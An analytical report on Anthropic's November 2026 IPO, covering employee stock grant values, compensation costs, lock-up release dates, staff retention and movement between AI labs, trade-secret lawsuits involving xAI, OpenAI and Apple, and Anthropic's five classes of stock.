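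The $965 billion valuation included the $65 billion that investors had just put in, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). If all of that money bought new shares, the new investors received 6.7% of the company, and there were about 15.3 billion shares before the round. Dividing the February valuation of $380 billion by that number gives a February price of about $25 a share. If Anthropic also issued other stock between February and May, the February price was a little higher.

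| Time of grant | Share price | RSUs worth $1 million | Value at $73.85, the low of 25 November | Value at $83, the offer price | Value at $121.04, the close on 3 December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2026 | About $25 | 40,000 | $2.95 million | $3.32 million | $4.84 million |
| Late May 2026 | About $58.90 | 16,978 | $1.25 million | $1.41 million | $2.06 million |
| IPO, November 2026 | $83 | 12,048 | $0.89 million | $1.00 million | $1.46 million |

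Between February and the IPO, Anthropic's fully diluted value rose almost fourfold, but the February grant rose only 3.3-fold. The company's value rose 56% after May, while the May grant gained 41%. The grants gained less because the company issued new shares, which diluted them. This didn't necessarily make the employees poorer, because investors paid for most of the new shares and the company has their money.

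The contrast would have been bigger if the recruits had received the same numbers of options instead. With exercise prices equal to the share price when the options were granted, the February recruit would have gained $2.32 million by the IPO, the May recruit about $409,000 and the November recruit nothing.

The date of a grant can therefore matter as much as its stated value. Nordeen and Karpathy announced their moves in May, shortly before Anthropic announced the $965 billion round. A $1 million award would have contained 40,000 shares at the February price but only about 17,000 at the new price. The real difference may have been much smaller, because directors who knew that investors were about to pay more would probably have had to value the shares above the February price even before the announcement.

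A rising share price also helps Anthropic keep its staff. To replace the February recruit's unearned shares at the time of the IPO, a rival would have had to offer more than three times the value Anthropic originally promised. The shares are now less of an attraction for new recruits. They can still rise, but candidates can buy them on the Nasdaq without working at Anthropic. Candidates who want shares before a listing have to look to companies that are still private, such as OpenAI.

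Staff can also get cash for their shares without an IPO. In October 2025, OpenAI arranged for more than 600 current and former employees to sell $6.6 billion of shares privately, an average of nearly $11 million each, according to 虎嗅网.

### What the awards cost Anthropic

Anthropic's staff grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Personnel expenses reached $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, up 486% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Of the increase of about $2.61 billion, stock awards accounted for $1.9 billion, or 73%, and cash pay for $510 million, or about 20%.

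Anthropic attributed both increases to hiring, but the average cost of an employee must also have risen, because personnel expenses grew almost sixfold in one year, while the staff took 21 months to grow 5.6-fold. Even if Anthropic had employed 5,300 people throughout the first half, the expense would have been about $1.2 million a year for each. The true average was higher, since the staff was still growing.

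Anthropic can afford share grants more easily than before. Personnel expenses fell as a share of revenue, from about 46% in the first half of 2025 to 19% a year later. Compute and infrastructure cost nearly three times as much as staff.

Granting stock uses no cash, but it shrinks existing shareholders' part of the company. The accounts show this cost imperfectly, because a company generally records an award at its value on the day of the grant and spreads that amount over the vesting period. The hypothetical engineer's RSUs would appear as an expense of $600,000 over four years, even if the shares she received were worth $2.4 million. The awards' percentage of the fully diluted share count is a better measure of what other shareholders have given up. At Anthropic, employees' 2.9 billion options and other awards make up about 16% of that count.

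If some of Anthropic's RSUs depended on a listing, the company may record another large expense in the fourth quarter. US accounting rules generally don't let a company record the cost of such awards until the listing happens, when it must record at once the part of the cost that covers work employees have already done. The stock expense in the first half therefore came mainly from awards without this condition.

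When employees pledge to donate shares, Anthropic matches them one for one, and about half the staff take part, according to 虎嗅网. Employees' Class E shares are separate and have no economic rights, according to Anthropic's S-1, so they don't add to employees' pay.

### When staff may sell

On the first day of trading, Anthropic let current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders sell up to a combined 315 million shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) puts the limit at 10% of the group's locked-up securities, which implies a total of about 3.15 billion. The 315 million shares were worth $30.6 billion at the first day's closing price. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of them staff sold.

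The lock-up then ends in stages.

| Earliest date | Additional shares that holders may sell |
| --- | --- |
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million, from staff and other insiders except the founders |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | Up to 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | About 1.7 billion |

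The amounts from 15 December to 2 February cover ordinary Class A shares and non-voting Class N shares, most of which belong to Anthropic's business partners. They are therefore not a forecast of staff sales. Fore reports that employees other than the founders may sell a further 35% of their stock after the 2026 results. If that percentage applies to the same 3.15 billion securities, that is about 1.1 billion shares, or roughly two-thirds of the shares released on that date. More shares become available after each later set of results until the lock-up ends.

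Each of the seven founders sold about 3.38 million shares in the IPO itself, at $83 a share. Each received about $280 million, and together they received $1.96 billion. The Amodeis sold only about 1.4% of their holdings this way. An employee who sold the full 10% on the first day sold a much larger fraction, though usually for far less money.

Requiring ordinary staff to sell through 10b5-1 plans is very unusual. Only 13% of the large US companies in the S&P 100 index required or encouraged even their directors and executives to trade solely through such plans, according to a review by the law firm Gibson Dunn. 华尔街见闻 cited the review in July, when Anthropic was still considering such a requirement. Most listed companies let employees trade for a few weeks after each set of results.

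According to the same report, Anthropic was stricter because it wanted to spread out employees' sales, which would put less pressure on the share price, and to keep sharing information freely inside the company. Dario Amodei gives staff long talks twice a month and writes candidly in the company's internal chat. The more that ordinary employees know about unreleased models or revenue, the greater the risk that one of them will trade on it illegally. With a plan already in place, employees can hear such news without affecting when their shares are sold, but they can't react quickly to a change in price.

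Many Anthropic employees would like to sell shares soon. Wealth advisers said some Anthropic clients were very confident in the company but worried about swings in its share price, 虎嗅网 reported. Selling some shares is sensible for people whose salary and savings both depend on one employer. Other clients were interested in exchange funds, which let investors swap shares in one company for part of a varied portfolio and defer tax on their gains. Waiting to sell can be risky, as Pau shows with a recent example in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. Shares in Cerebras, which makes AI chips, fell sharply in the six months after its IPO, and employees who kept theirs lost money.

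Michael Kramer, a fund manager writing for MarketWatch, warned that the releases could push Anthropic's shares down over the next year. By 2 February the number of shares available to trade could rise from 1.127 billion to about 2.75 billion. But investors have known the dates since before the IPO, so today's price should already reflect much of the expected selling. Nasdaq-100 index funds are also due to buy shares six days after the next release, which should absorb some of the supply.

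### Whether rich employees will leave

On the morning of the listing, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether the listing would prompt staff to leave. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had worried that sudden wealth could distract staff from the company's work on AI safety, according to Kanchwala in *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*.

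A lock-up limits when employees may sell shares they have earned, whether or not they resign. Only the unearned part of an award gives them a financial reason to stay. Under a four-year schedule, someone who joined in 2022 has earned all of the original grant. That person might have $200 million and would forfeit nothing by leaving, unless Anthropic has since made further awards. A recruit from early 2026 has far less money but would lose most or all of the award by leaving. On financial grounds alone, Anthropic therefore has more reason to worry about its early researchers than about CRN's five.

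Some people may leave for other reasons now that they can afford to. In Anthropic's own research on working conditions, published in October, one employee reported constant pressure to finish work as fast as possible, and another was expected to do in a week what might take three months elsewhere. Motives for joining probably matter too. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, distinguishes the company's "true believers" from its "IPO hopefuls", and the second group has less reason to stay once the shares are easy to sell.

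The best-known evidence on this question is economist Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2011), which compares companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one, withdrew and stayed private. Simply comparing companies before and after their IPOs would be misleading, because many go public just after an unusually productive period and would have slowed down anyway.

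Companies may also withdraw because their prospects have worsened, which would distort the comparison. To account for this, Bernstein used movements in the Nasdaq index while the companies were collecting orders from investors. A fall in the market makes a company more likely to cancel its IPO, but a few bad weeks should have little direct effect on what its inventors produce years later. The sample covered filings from 1985 to 2003. Almost a third of the cancellations came in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst, according to a summary by the business school where he taught (Stanford GSB, 2013).

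Bernstein measured the quality of inventions by how often later patents cited them. In the five years after an IPO, the average quality of a company's patents fell by about 40%, while it changed little at companies that stayed private. In the 2011 draft, Bernstein had reported a 50% decline in the novelty of inventions compared with the private companies.

Bernstein also tracked which individual inventors stayed, left and arrived. Inventors were roughly 18% more likely to leave after an IPO, and more likely to start companies, according to SSTI, a US organization that promotes technology-based economic growth. If 20 in 100 would have left without an IPO, about 24 would leave after one if the 18% is a relative increase, or 38 if it is in percentage points. Bernstein suggested that a windfall may make people more willing to take risks, or that some inventors prefer working at young companies.

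Departures explained only part of the decline, because the inventors who stayed also became less productive. A company that kept all its staff might still have produced weaker inventions. The published version, *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015), adds that listed companies attracted new people and acquired inventions from outside. A listing can therefore increase both departures and recruitment.

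The direction of these findings is relevant to Anthropic, but the percentages probably don't apply to it. Patents are a poor measure of research at an AI lab, which may keep its best methods secret. Most companies in the sample were far smaller than Anthropic, and few of their inventors can have become as rich as its early staff, whose larger windfalls might cause more departures. But a researcher who leaves a frontier lab loses access to computing power that even a very rich person would struggle to replace. Bernstein's method is also most informative about companies that might have cancelled their IPOs in a weak market. Anthropic's offering met strong demand, so Anthropic was probably not one of them.

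There is little sign of an exodus so far. On 25 November, 新浪网's *Anthropic刚上市就遭 “失血”！Claude Code核心再传跳槽OpenAI* (2026) reported a rumor that Thariq Shihipar, an engineer who had worked on Claude Code, had joined OpenAI. Shihipar had left in October, before the shares began trading, although the headline describes Anthropic as "losing blood" just after its listing. No prominent resignations since 19 November appear to have become public by early December.

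Two and a half weeks is too short for this to be very reassuring. Staff could sell at most a tenth of their locked-up shares on the first day, and many may wait for later releases or their next vesting date before deciding whether to leave. The months after the 2026 results, when employees can sell another 35%, will be a better test.

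## How people move between AI companies, and what they can take with them

Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers in 2025 for each one who left, according to figures that Nolan published in August 2026. OpenAI hired 5.7 for each departure and Meta hired three. At Google DeepMind the ratio had fallen to about 2 to 1 by the third quarter of 2026. The figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that said in a press release that it uses its records to predict how innovative technology companies will be (Zeki Data, 2025). It therefore has a commercial interest in persuading people that such counts matter.

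### Counting arrivals and departures

Zeki compiled its data in August 2026 from public information about 20,900 people at ten companies. It counted research scientists, several kinds of engineers and members of technical staff, but not managers, executives, interns, non-technical staff or anyone who deals mainly with customers. The figures therefore exclude hires like Boyd, Hughes and Mellet. Karpathy and Nordeen probably fit Zeki's definition, but neither came to Anthropic from OpenAI, Meta or DeepMind.

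The DeepMind figure also covers a different period, the third quarter of 2026, which had at least a month left when Zeki collected the data. The ratios for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cover 2025.

Zeki calculates the ratio by dividing the number of people who joined a company by the number who left in the same period. A fast-growing company will have a high ratio even if its staff are no more loyal than anyone else's. In this invented example, three labs each start the year with 1,000 researchers.

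| Lab | Researchers who leave | Growth over the year | Researchers hired | Arrivals per departure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 10% | 200 | 2 |
| B | 100 | 150% | 1,600 | 16 |
| C | 200 | 150% | 1,700 | 8.5 |

Researchers at lab C are twice as likely to leave as those at lab A, yet lab C's ratio is more than four times as high. The ratio equals 1 + *g*/*d*, where *g* is staff growth and *d* is departures, both as a share of staff at the start of the year.

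Zeki also estimated that research and engineering staff have grown by 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. At those rates, the formula implies that Anthropic lost about 7% of these employees in 2025 and OpenAI about 21%. If OpenAI had grown as fast as Anthropic and still lost 21%, its ratio would have been 8.4 rather than 5.7, still well below Anthropic's 22. Anthropic therefore seems to have kept its people better. The estimate is rough, because it combines average growth over several years with a ratio for one year. Anthropic's fast growth may also have reduced the share of staff who left. People rarely resign in their first months, when they would often forfeit all their shares, and at a company growing by 152% a year, more than half the staff at the end of a year joined during it.

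DeepMind's ratio was about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023. It has since fallen to 2 to 1, which could mean that more people are leaving, that DeepMind is hiring fewer, or both. For example, if a lab lost ten people in each of two periods but cut its hiring from 120 to 20, its ratio would fall from 12 to 2. DeepMind is still gaining staff, and its research and engineering workforce has grown by 27% a year.

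DeepMind probably hired more specialists in large language models and multimodal systems, which handle images and sound as well as text, than it lost in the past year. Nolan's article describes a "net loss" because these specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left and only 15.6% of those who joined, but the two groups differ in size. If two people joined for each one who left, then for every 100 departures DeepMind lost about 19 of these specialists and gained about 31. It may still have lost its most experienced ones.

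Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. By Zeki's count, DeepMind made 49% of research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI gained the most. Some of that fall was inevitable as more labs began recruiting in the region.

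An older count suggests similar preferences. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the venture capital firm SignalFire found engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way, and almost 11 times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the reverse. If SignalFire counted only moves, the size of the companies explains part of the difference. For example, if DeepMind had five times as many engineers as Anthropic, and an engineer at either was equally likely to switch to the other, five would move to Anthropic for every one who moved to DeepMind.

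SignalFire's retention rates are a better guide to how well each company kept its staff. In 2025, Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. DeepMind's rate was close to Anthropic's even though the few engineers who moved between the two companies mostly went to Anthropic.

### Why people left DeepMind, and who went elsewhere

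Nolan reports that people left DeepMind for reasons ranging from rivals' cash offers to low morale. The account is based on three current and two former employees, too few to show which reason was most common. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 expected a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, pointed to DeepMind's limits on publishing as another possible cause. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced stricter internal reviews of research papers and a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI. Academic researchers build their reputations by publishing, so DeepMind had become less attractive to them. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publication. The new rules may help explain why people left, but they don't explain well why so many chose Anthropic, which also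 keeps its best training methods secret.

Some of the best-known people chose other employers. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, announced in June 2026 that he was going to OpenAI, two days before Jumper announced his move to Anthropic. Shazeer helped invent the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. According to Axios, Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to bring him and part of his team from the start-up Character.AI. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were then expected to list their shares, so the prospect of an IPO might have drawn him away from Google but does not explain why he chose OpenAI over Anthropic.

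Others started their own companies. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and an employee for 27 years, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, had left earlier in the year to found Ineffable Intelligence, which investors valued at $5.1 billion after its first funding round. Stars in other fields do this too. Groysberg, Nanda and Prats (2007), in *Does Individual Performance Affect Entrepreneurial Mobility?*, found that top-ranked Wall Street analysts were more likely than other analysts to start businesses.

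xAI has lost its entire founding group apart from Musk. All 11 of his original co-founders had gone by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026). Nordeen was one of them, so his move to Anthropic says as much about conditions at xAI as about Anthropic's appeal.

People also leave Anthropic and move between its competitors. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in August 2024, stayed for about six months and then went to Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, left Anthropic in July 2025 for the company behind the code editor Cursor and returned within weeks. Barret Zoph left Thinking Machines in January 2026, went back to OpenAI and was leaving again by June.

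### What employers offer people to stay

In 2025, Reuters reported that OpenAI had offered some researchers retention bonuses of more than $2 million, plus at least $20 million in additional equity, to stop them from joining Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Some of OpenAI's top researchers were earning more than $10 million a year. Even so, about 20 of the first 60 people at Thinking Machines came from OpenAI. xAI offered two engineers, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, millions of dollars in cash and equity, but both accepted offers from OpenAI anyway.

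Google paid to bring Shazeer back, and he stayed for less than two years. DeepMind has also made some researchers wait before they can work for a competitor. Microsoft has drawn more attention for recruiting people than for keeping them. DeepMind employees named it and Meta as sources of aggressive cash offers. There appears to be no public account of Microsoft trying to keep Boyd.

### Noncompetes in California and Britain

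A noncompete is a contract term that bars a departing employee from working for a rival for a set time. California has refused to enforce almost all noncompetes since the nineteenth century, and since 2024 it has applied the same rule to contracts signed in other states. OpenAI and Anthropic are in California, as are most of Google's AI staff in the United States, so an engineer can generally leave one of these companies and join another without a waiting period.

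Some companies have argued that a former employee in a similar job will inevitably use their secrets. Courts in a number of US states accept this theory, known as inevitable disclosure, and may delay or restrict the new job, but California courts do not accept it. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a California court reasoned that the theory would turn an ordinary employment contract into a noncompete.

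Washington State, where Microsoft has its headquarters, still allowed noncompetes for well-paid employees when Boyd left. It is not public whether he had signed one.

In Britain, courts will enforce a noncompete if it protects a legitimate interest, such as confidential information, and lasts no longer than that interest requires. DeepMind, whose main office is in London, has reportedly held some researchers to noncompetes of six to 12 months while paying their normal salaries. If Jumper, Adler or Pritzel had such a term and left in late June 2026, they could not start at Anthropic before late December. Their contracts are not public, and the term does not apply to everyone at DeepMind.

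A paid wait of this kind is expensive because the company pays a full salary for no work, but it reduces what a rival can learn. Anthropic released at least three new models between April and August 2026, so a researcher who stopped work for a year would return with knowledge several models old. The wait is also hard on the researcher, whose skills go out of date just as quickly.

### What counts as stealing a trade secret

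An employer that cannot stop people from leaving can still stop them from taking its trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that the owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal law, lets a company sue anyone who acquires such a secret by improper means, or discloses or uses it without permission. A court can order the defendant to stop, award damages or a royalty, and add a penalty if the theft was willful and malicious, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026).

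Most AI engineers also sign a confidentiality agreement. Li's agreement with xAI covered inventions, ideas and processes as well as trade secrets, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*. An employee can therefore break such an agreement by sharing information that is not a trade secret.

### xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI in quick succession, nearly all of them for OpenAI. xAI first sued Li, a former researcher, on 28 August. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleged that he sold about $7 million of its shares, resigned three days later, and then admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had taken secrets. Li has denied wrongdoing. A court temporarily barred him from working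 at OpenAI until xAI could confirm that he no longer had its files, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

On 24 September xAI sued OpenAI as well. It accused OpenAI of recruiting people who knew xAI's source code and its "operational advantages in launching data centers", according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accuses rival OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* (2025).

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that "mere access is not misuse" and that xAI had never alleged an actual transfer of secrets. xAI had emphasized a link to online storage that an OpenAI recruiter sent to Li the day before he allegedly uploaded xAI's code. OpenAI replied that the link led to human resources paperwork, and that xAI itself said Li had uploaded the code to his own account.

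At this stage of a US lawsuit, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they make a plausible case. Judge Rita Lin gave her tentative view in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026), which discusses the eight people one by one.

| Former xAI employee | What xAI alleged | Why Lin thought it was not enough |
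| --- | --- | --- |
| Li | Copied the source code while OpenAI was recruiting him | He never worked at OpenAI, and nothing suggested that OpenAI had told him to do it |
| Fraiture | Copied source code and a video of Musk to his own device about a month before he started at OpenAI | No sign that he used either at OpenAI |
| A finance executive | Reacted with hostility when xAI asked for a certification on departure | People can be hostile to a former employer for many reasons |
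| Two employees | Shared confidential information with an unnamed third party | It may not have included trade secrets, and nothing showed that they did it as part of their work for OpenAI |
| One employee | Tried to get at xAI's information | The attempt failed |
| Two employees | Joined OpenAI | xAI alleged nothing specific that they had done |

The failed attempt involved an internal document on data center optimization, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). Lin dismissed the case on 24 February but let xAI file a new version by 17 March. She refused xAI's request for six more months to look for evidence because the company should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

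The new version focused on a presentation that Li had allegedly given during his interviews. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and wanted to find out how xAI had built its Grok 4 model, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had already told the court that the presentation never took place. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case for good. She wrote that if she allowed the case to proceed, employers would risk being sued "any time they inquire about a candidate’s past work", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

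xAI has appealed. In August it told the appeals court that Lin had set "an impossibly high bar" and given dishonest companies a guide to avoiding liability, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). No decision appears to have come by early December.

xAI's complaint about the high bar has some force. A company can rarely see what happens inside a competitor's offices, and it gets the right to demand internal records only if its case survives this first stage. Lin's worry is also reasonable, because without her rule an honest employer could face a lawsuit whenever a new recruit turned out to have kept old files. Beck Reed Riden points out that xAI's early success against Li weakened its case against OpenAI. The order that kept him out of OpenAI also meant that he could never have used anything there.

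Lin decided that xAI had not made a plausible case against OpenAI. She did not decide whether Li or anyone else stole secrets, and xAI's separate case against Li was still active in June.

### Apple's case and the problem of proving use

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, less than a month after Lin's final ruling for OpenAI. The defendants include two former Apple employees, OpenAI's chief hardware officer Tang Tan and the engineer Chang Liu. Apple alleges that Liu, while working at OpenAI, got into Apple's internal network through a former colleague's laptop, according to Quartz (2026). In August, Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

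These are only allegations, but they describe misconduct by people already working for the new employer, which xAI's complaint lacked. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, made a similar distinction in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026). He said that hiring hundreds of people from Apple was legal in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if those hires had brought confidential documents and the company was using them.

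Even a company that wins access to a rival's records may struggle to prove that the rival used its secrets. In older cases, the evidence was often visible from outside. For example, one software company's products contained the same odd bugs as Autodesk's. In another case, a competitor of the self-driving car company WeRide showed off advanced driving abilities only ten weeks after an employee left WeRide. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed them so fast, and this persuaded a court to act against the competitor. A similar jump would prove much less about an AI lab, because all the leading labs improve quickly.

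Beck Reed Riden argues that proof is harder still because even the people who build AI models do not fully understand how they work, but this is probably overstated. It may be impossible to show that a stolen method gave a model a particular ability, but investigators could show that the lab used the method by checking its code, training logs and employees' messages, which doesn't require understanding the model.

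Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* said AI companies are turning to trade secret lawsuits because engineers are in high demand and other legal protection for AI technology is thin. Lawyers who bring such cases have an interest in saying so, but xAI's and Apple's suits fit that explanation.

### Skills people may use and secrets they may not

An experienced employee's general skill belongs to the employee, but the former employer's confidential details do not, even if the employee has memorized them and taken no files. These examples are hypothetical, but they match the kinds of work done by the five hires CRN named.

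| Work | General skill | Confidential detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Judging whether the results of small training runs will hold for a large one | The mix of data in a former employer's unreleased model |
| Running infrastructure | Designing software that recovers from hardware failures | The former employer's source code |
| Leasing data centers | Knowing which lease terms landlords will usually give up | The lowest rent a former employer has privately agreed to accept |
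| Building supercomputers | Diagnosing faults in a network of thousands of chips | A rival's unpublished network design |
| Selling to start-ups | Explaining a technical product to an engineer | A list of customers and the discounts they get |

The line is least clear for failed experiments. Suppose a researcher's old lab spent $50 million to learn that a promising training method does not work for large models. That result can be a trade secret, because knowing it would save a competitor $50 million. But the researcher cannot forget it, and will be unenthusiastic when a new colleague suggests the method. People outside that conversation are unlikely to find out why the new lab never tried it.

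Nordeen's job shows how close an employee's experience can be to a former employer's trade secrets. He helped build up xAI's computing power before he joined Anthropic to work on the same thing, and xAI told the court in 2025 that its way of launching data centers was a trade secret. He can use his experience, but not xAI's confidential designs. Anthropic's rental of Colossus complicates the matter, because xAI's parent company is now its supplier and has presumably told Anthropic a good deal about the site. No former employer appears to have sued Anthropic over any of the five hires CRN named.

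### Whether stars perform as well after they move

Employers expect a new recruit to be as good as before, even if the person brings no secrets. The best-known test of that expectation comes from Wall Street. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) followed 1,052 stock and bond analysts at 78 US investment banks from 1988 to 1996. An analyst counted as a star if *Institutional Investor* magazine ranked them among the best in an industry, based on votes by professional investors. Fewer than 5% of analysts made the list in 1996.

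Analysts are well suited to such a study because their employer is the main thing that changes when they switch banks. They usually cover the same companies for the same investors, and most stay in New York. Of the stars who moved, 46% did poorly in the following year. Their performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later.

The type of move made a large difference. Groysberg and colleagues compared the six biggest banks, which gave analysts the most support, with the other 72.

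| Type of move | Share of moves | Performance afterward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From one of the six biggest banks to a smaller one | About 25% | The largest drop |
| Between banks with similar resources | 57% | A drop for two years, then a recovery |
| From a smaller bank to one of the six | 18% | No significant drop |

*Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008), the academic version of the research, also found no significant decline in performance among stars who brought colleagues with them, while those who moved alone did worse. Women were another exception. They tended to stay successful with or without a team, according to American Banker's *How Women Succeed on Wall Street*.

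This is because a star's results depend partly on the employer. One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information that an assistant at Merrill would have found in less than an hour. New colleagues who resent a star's pay may also withhold help. Groysberg and colleagues found that the teams around a new star suffered too, sometimes for years. When a bank announced such a hire, its share price fell by 0.74% on average, costing its investors about $24 million.

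The 2004 article concludes that companies cannot gain an advantage by hiring stars, which goes further than its results support. Analysts who moved to stronger banks or came with a team did about as well as before. The ranking is also a demanding measure. One of the article's examples of decline is an analyst who fell from first in his field to third, and most employers would still be glad to have him. People often change jobs at the height of their success, when their results are likely to slip wherever they work. The article's comparison with stars who stayed put corrects for some of this, but not for the possibility that people moved because they expected a bad year.

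### How far the Wall Street findings apply to AI

An AI researcher probably depends on the employer even more than an analyst does. Pretraining requires thousands of chips, a large store of prepared data, and software written by hundreds of colleagues. A researcher who changes labs has to learn new tools before running a useful experiment. But much of the basic knowledge is public, and most labs use the same programming languages and many of the same chips. Nobody ranks AI researchers every year as Institutional Investor ranks analysts, so there is no comparable way to measure whether they get worse when they move.

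The direction of the move would matter for CRN's five as it did for the analysts. Karpathy went from his own small start-up to a lab with billions of dollars of computing power, which resembles a move to a stronger bank, where the analysts' performance held up. Boyd and Mellet left much larger companies. At Microsoft, Boyd could rely on systems that thousands of people had built over many years, while at Anthropic his job is partly to create them. His case is closer to the moves that went badly, although Anthropic hired him to do that work. Hughes went from landlord to tenant, and the study has no equivalent for that move.

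Jumper, Adler and Pritzel had worked together on AlphaFold, which might help them, but they are only part of that team. By Zeki's count, 13 of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 authors have left DeepMind, and only these three have been publicly linked with Anthropic.

A 20% decline would matter less in AI research than in investment banking, because a few large discoveries can pay for everything else. An analyst's report offered a bank no comparable windfall. Suppose an AI researcher has a 25% chance each year of finding a method that halves the cost of a $366 million training run. The expected saving is about $46 million. If changing employers cuts that chance by a fifth, to 20%, the expected saving is still about $37 million. A lab could pay the researcher many millions of dollars a year and expect to save more than it spent.

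The effect on colleagues may be the more useful warning for Anthropic, which has hired many famous people in a short time. A separate study of analysts from 1996 to 2001 found that stars made their teams more effective up to a point, after which adding more did harm, according to strategy+business. Karpathy, who joined an existing pretraining team under Joseph, and the former technology chiefs who took jobs without management duties did not arrive as their colleagues' new boss, so they avoided one common cause of resentment.

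Within three years, about 36% of the Wall Street stars had also left the bank that hired them, and another 29% left in the two years after that. At that rate, roughly two of CRN's five would leave Anthropic by the middle of 2029 and three by the middle of 2031. Unearned shares may keep them longer, but if their original grants vest over the usual four years, everyone on the list will have earned theirs in full at about the same time in 2030.

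## Employee votes, safety commitments and a larger staff

Anthropic's employees own shares, and before the listing the company also created a class of stock for them that has no financial value but carries votes on a few matters. More than four-fifths of the current staff joined after 2024, so recent recruits could have a large say in any such vote.

### Five classes of stock

Many technology companies give their founders extra votes so that the founders keep control after the company goes public. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic has five classes, three of which give their holders no claim on the company's profits or assets.

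| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
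| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which has the only share | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |

The Trust fills four of the board's seven seats, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*. The votes attached to the Class F share decide who gets the other three seats and almost everything else that stockholders vote on. Without that share, the founders would have had only a limited say after the listing, because each owns about 2% of the company (The Next Web, *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*). They can also vote their own Class A shares. If all seven founders vote the same way, they have at least 56% of the general votes.

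Four founders are enough to decide how to use the Class F share. If a majority of the founders can't agree, its votes follow the split among the Class A shares, so ordinary stockholders in effect decide the matter. Employees who have kept their Class A shares would then have more influence. A group with 10% of those shares normally has about 5% of the general votes, but in a founders' deadlock it would in effect have 10%.

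The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, but the Trust's share has no end date. After the Class F share disappears, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so an outside investor couldn't replace the whole board at one meeting.

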